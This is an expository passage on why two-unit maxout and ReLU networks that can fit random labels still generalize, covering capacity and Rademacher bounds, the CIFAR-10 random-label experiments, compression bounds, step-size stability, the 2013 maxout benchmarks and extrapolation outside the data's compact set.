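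Fitting any labels takes even fewer pieces than this. Along a direction in which the n points have different positions, straight lines can join the labels using at most n − 1 segments, so the two units need at most n pieces in total. Each piece has one slope and one constant, and the direction takes d numbers, for a total of 2n + d adjustable numbers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, obtain the same count for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the count is 103,072.

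### Few pieces and many samples

A good fit is informative if the network could not have fitted most other labels equally well. With one input, we can check this by counting. Suppose each label is plus or minus and the network predicts the sign of h₁ − h₂. With ten pieces per unit, the output has at most 19 segments, so it changes sign at most 19 times. The network can therefore produce at most about 10⁴⁰ of the about 10³⁰¹ possible labelings of 1,000 points.

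For a single pattern chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at most e^(−2nt²) that its accuracy on the n sampled labels exceeds its expected accuracy on fresh labels at the same points by t or more. Summing this bound over all 10⁴⁰ patterns shows that, with probability at least 99%, no network of this size has a gap above 0.22 between these two accuracies. With 100,000 samples, the limit falls to 0.03. A similar bound holds at new points drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

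For more inputs, the argument uses the network's capacity instead of the direct count. Capacity is the largest number of points that the network can label in every possible way, and the earlier count of weights bounded it by the order of dk log k. The logarithm is necessary because the points where a single unit stays below a threshold form an intersection of k half-spaces, and Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018) proved in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* that such intersections have a capacity of order dk log k for four or more inputs. They note that several learning theory papers had wrongly assumed dk.

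The gap between the errors on the samples and at new points is then at most of order √(dk log k / n), up to logarithms. Kanj and Lee's squared error of order σ²dk/n, reached from a good starting point, also depends on the ratio of dk to n. When k reaches n, as in the label-fitting formula, the bound on the gap is too large to be useful.

The constants in general bounds can be very large. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses a bound of 72√(V/n), where V is the capacity and n is the number of samples. For one input and ten pieces per unit, V is 20, so with 100,000 samples the bound is 1.02. This guarantees nothing, because a gap in accuracy cannot exceed 1. Direct counting gives a bound of 0.03 for the same network.

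All of these guarantees hold for every distribution of the data, as long as new points come from the same distribution as the samples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a family of functions has such a guarantee exactly when its capacity is finite. Finite capacity alone doesn't make predictions good, because a network with too few pieces has a large error both on the samples and elsewhere.

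### Small weights

Limiting the size of the weights can replace limiting their number, an idea that Zhao traces to margin-based bounds from the 1990s. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best function in a family correlates with random labels of 1 and −1. The gap between the error on the n samples and the error at new points is at most a fixed multiple of this complexity, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

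Suppose all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, and the weights and constant of each affine piece form a vector of length at most B. On n samples, the best such piece has an average correlation with random labels, called the Rademacher complexity, of at most √2·B/√n. The complexity of a maximum or a difference is at most the sum of the complexities of its parts, so a network of two units with k pieces each has a complexity of at most 2√2·kB/√n. For k = 10 and B = 1, this bound is 0.1 with 80,000 samples. The input dimension d does not appear in the bound.

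Fitting noise requires large weights. Suppose 1,000 equally spaced points on [0, 1] each have a random label of 1 or −1. Where neighbouring labels differ, the output must have a slope of about ±2,000 somewhere between them. There are about 250 runs of −1, and the slope must rise by about 4,000 across each one. As in the earlier zigzag example, these rises add up in h₁, so its slopes span a range of about a million, compared with 4 for the five-point approximation to sin(πx). The methods of Siahkamari and colleagues and of Balázs both penalize steep slopes, which discourages fitting noise.

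Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind are typically too weak to guarantee anything for trained networks that fit their data exactly.

### The random-label experiments

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks can fit meaningless labels. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and then replaced every training label with a random class. With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Without any regularisation, the results were:

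| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks also fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels.

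Since such networks can match random labels, their Rademacher complexity is close to 1, and bounds based on it are trivial. A bound that depends only on the architecture must hold for both columns of test results in the table, so it cannot explain why networks trained on the true labels predict well.

Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference either. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the true labels with random image cropping and a penalty on large weights, and it still reached 85.75% without either. The penalty didn't stop that network from fitting random labels, although it did stop AlexNet.

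Noisy labels also limit how small a valid bound on the gap can be. If 10% of labels are unavoidably wrong, even the best predictor has an error of 10% on new data. As Sterkenburg and colleagues observe, a network with no training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points however large n is, so no valid bound can be lower than that.

### Why networks that can fit noise still predict well

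One explanation is that most of the weight settings that fit well-structured data also predict well. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a network drawn uniformly at random from all weight settings that match the samples. Suppose a fraction p of all weight settings computes nearly the right function. A setting that is wrong on at least a fraction t of inputs matches n random samples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). Once tn is well above ln(1/p), the bad settings that still match the samples take up far less volume than the good ones.

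We therefore need to know how large p is. If a small network of width w and depth d′ can compute the function, many settings of the weights in a larger network of width W and depth D compute it too, because many of the remaining weights have no effect. Madhow and Wang prove that the chance of a wrong prediction is then of order wd′WD/n, up to logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs. For example, two units with eight pieces each convert to a ReLU network of width 24 and depth 3. Inside a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, the rate is about 720,000/n, ignoring those logarithms and factors, although the larger network has about nine million weights.

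The guarantee also allows corrupted labels, but only a small fraction of them. If a fraction q of the labels is corrupted, the error is of order Wq for sufficiently deep networks, so for W = 1,000 the guarantee is informative only when q is well below 0.1%. Random selection is also not a practical training method. The result shows that if some small network fits the data, good prediction does not require a training algorithm biased toward simple functions.

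Another explanation relies on compression. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a long-known bound for a network that can be stored in C bits. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new data is at most its training error plus

√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound depends on the length of the description of the function found, not on the size of the family. Labels drawn at random from ten classes carry about 3.3 bits each, so describing a network that has memorised 50,000 of them takes about 166,000 bits, given the images. The square-root term in the bound is then 1.07, which is more than the largest possible error rate, so the bound guarantees nothing. If a network fits the true labels and its description compresses to 10,000 bits, the term is 0.26 for δ = 0.01.

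Wilson argues that the phenomenon is not specific to neural networks. A degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term can fit pure noise, yet gives a reasonable curve when the data have structure.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to presenting such results as a general principle that simpler functions predict better. Whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and the compression bound is tight only if functions that fit the data are short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the data. Madhow and Wang's theorem also assumes that a small network computes the target function. The universal approximation theorem justifies neither assumption, because it covers every continuous function, including those that no small network can approximate.

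Experiments suggest how the two kinds of fit differ. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10. With true labels, the networks largely agreed on new images. With random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on new ones. This suggests that a fit can be checked without new labels by training the network from several starts and comparing the outputs at new inputs. Disagreement is a warning, but agreement is weak evidence of a good fit, because the label-fitting formula has no starting weights and gives the same network every time.

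*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the inner layers of networks trained on true labels have low rank, meaning they respond to few independent directions, while training on random labels produces much higher rank. Yet a network that has memorised wrong labels may still hold information about the right ones. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes classifiers that are built from networks trained on shuffled labels and do well on test data with true labels.

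### What the step size can and cannot do

Each step of gradient descent subtracts η times the slope of the error from the weights, where η is the step size. Along a direction in which the error has curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from a minimum by 1 − ηλ. The weights stay near the minimum only if λ is at most 2/η, so gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at sharply curved minima.

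*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) finds that in ReLU networks with one input, large steps lead to more regular functions, while small steps reach a lower training error and overfit. The benefit of large steps fades with more inputs. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that the worst-case squared error of stable minima cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of samples and d the number of inputs. With ten inputs, a worst-case error of 0.01 then takes about 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constants.

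The reason is that a ReLU unit active on only a few samples adds little curvature, even with very large weights. In one of their experiments, training with a large step size produced many such units and an error of about 1.105, compared with 0.055 when they added a penalty on the weights.

The two-unit network has an extreme form of this weakness. At each sample, its output is linear in the weights of the largest piece in each unit, so the curvature does not depend on the size of the weights. Suppose the loss is half the average squared error and the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin. If c is slightly above its minimum in the label-fitting formula, every sample has its own piece in each unit, and the largest curvature is at most 4/n. If each unit has a single piece, it is at least 2. Large steps therefore do not rule out memorised labels, and doing so requires a limit on k or a penalty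 on the slopes.

### The maxout experiments of 2013

Goodfellow and colleagues reported record results on several image benchmarks in the paper that contains the two-unit theorem. Their networks all had layers of many small units and were trained with dropout.

On MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, a network with two maxout layers and no information about the arrangement of the pixels misclassified 0.94% of the test images. A network with three convolutional maxout layers, in which each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, misclassified 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, three convolutional maxout layers and one fully connected layer had a test error of 11.68%, compared with 14.98% for the best earlier method without extra training images. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images reduced this to 9.38% in the results table, or 9.35% in the text.

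Dropout cut the validation error on CIFAR-10 by more than 25% with the architecture unchanged. The network could represent the same functions with and without dropout, so the theorem cannot explain the improvement.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared maxout with ReLU units by trying ten random training schedules on each of four architectures, with the same preprocessing. Maxout clearly outperformed ReLU networks with the same number of units. ReLU networks came close to its performance only when they had k times as many units, and therefore about k times as many weights.

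"Maxout Networks" attributes the advantage to easier training. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 passes no gradient back, so training has difficulty reactivating it, and under dropout the share of such units rose to 60%. Adding a constant 0 to the maximum in each maxout unit, which makes it a group of pooled ReLU units, raised the best validation error on MNIST from 1.04% to over 1.2%. In a network with 2,400 affine functions, 17.6% of the functions in one layer and 39.2% in the other went unused with the constant, compared with only two functions in the whole network without it.

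These benchmarks no longer separate leading methods. Networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of other images misclassify about 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and researchers now use the dataset mainly for quick experiments. Attri and Guth completed 240 training runs on all or part of it in about 11 hours on one graphics processor. Maxout units have not replaced ReLU units. In 2022, Montúfar and colleagues described ReLU units as more popular in applications and much more thoroughly studied. Recent work on maxout mostly concerns theory, such as counting regions, or regression with a few pieces.

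### Outside the compact set

The theorem and the sampling guarantees apply only to inputs in the compact set C. Outside C, a two-unit network eventually becomes affine along every ray, and the piece of each unit with the largest slope in the ray's direction determines the predictions far away.

In the approximation to sin(πx) with two pieces per unit, the active pieces to the right of the data are 2x and 4x − 2, so the output there is their difference, −2x + 2. This gives −2 at x = 2 and −18 at x = 10, although the sine is 0 at both points. If the sign of the output decided between two classes and a logistic function converted it to a probability, the network would give the negative class a probability of 99.999998% at x = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that, in general, the confidence of ReLU classifiers approaches certainty far from the data.

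Data from inside C cannot correct this. Adding the piece 100x − 98 to h₁ leaves the output on [−1, 1] unchanged, because the piece lies below 2x for all x < 1, but it changes the output at x = 2 from −2 to 96. Far out in any direction, the label-fitting formula outputs the label of the sample that lies farthest in that direction. That prediction may look reasonable, but it is no better justified than the other two.

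Errors can also grow near the edge of the data, before the inputs leave C. For ReLU networks with one input trained with large steps, earlier work established a squared error of order n^(−4/5) on an interval strictly inside the range of the data. Liang and colleagues prove that over the whole range the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes at least 10,000 samples instead of about 320. With many inputs, most points are near the edge. In the unit cube, 65% of the volume lies within 0.05 of the boundary with ten inputs, and 99.997% with 100 inputs.

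One can replace every input with the nearest point of C before evaluating the network. For x = 10, the sine approximation then outputs its value at x = 1, which is 0. This keeps the output within the range it has on C, but the error outside C still depends on how much f changes there.
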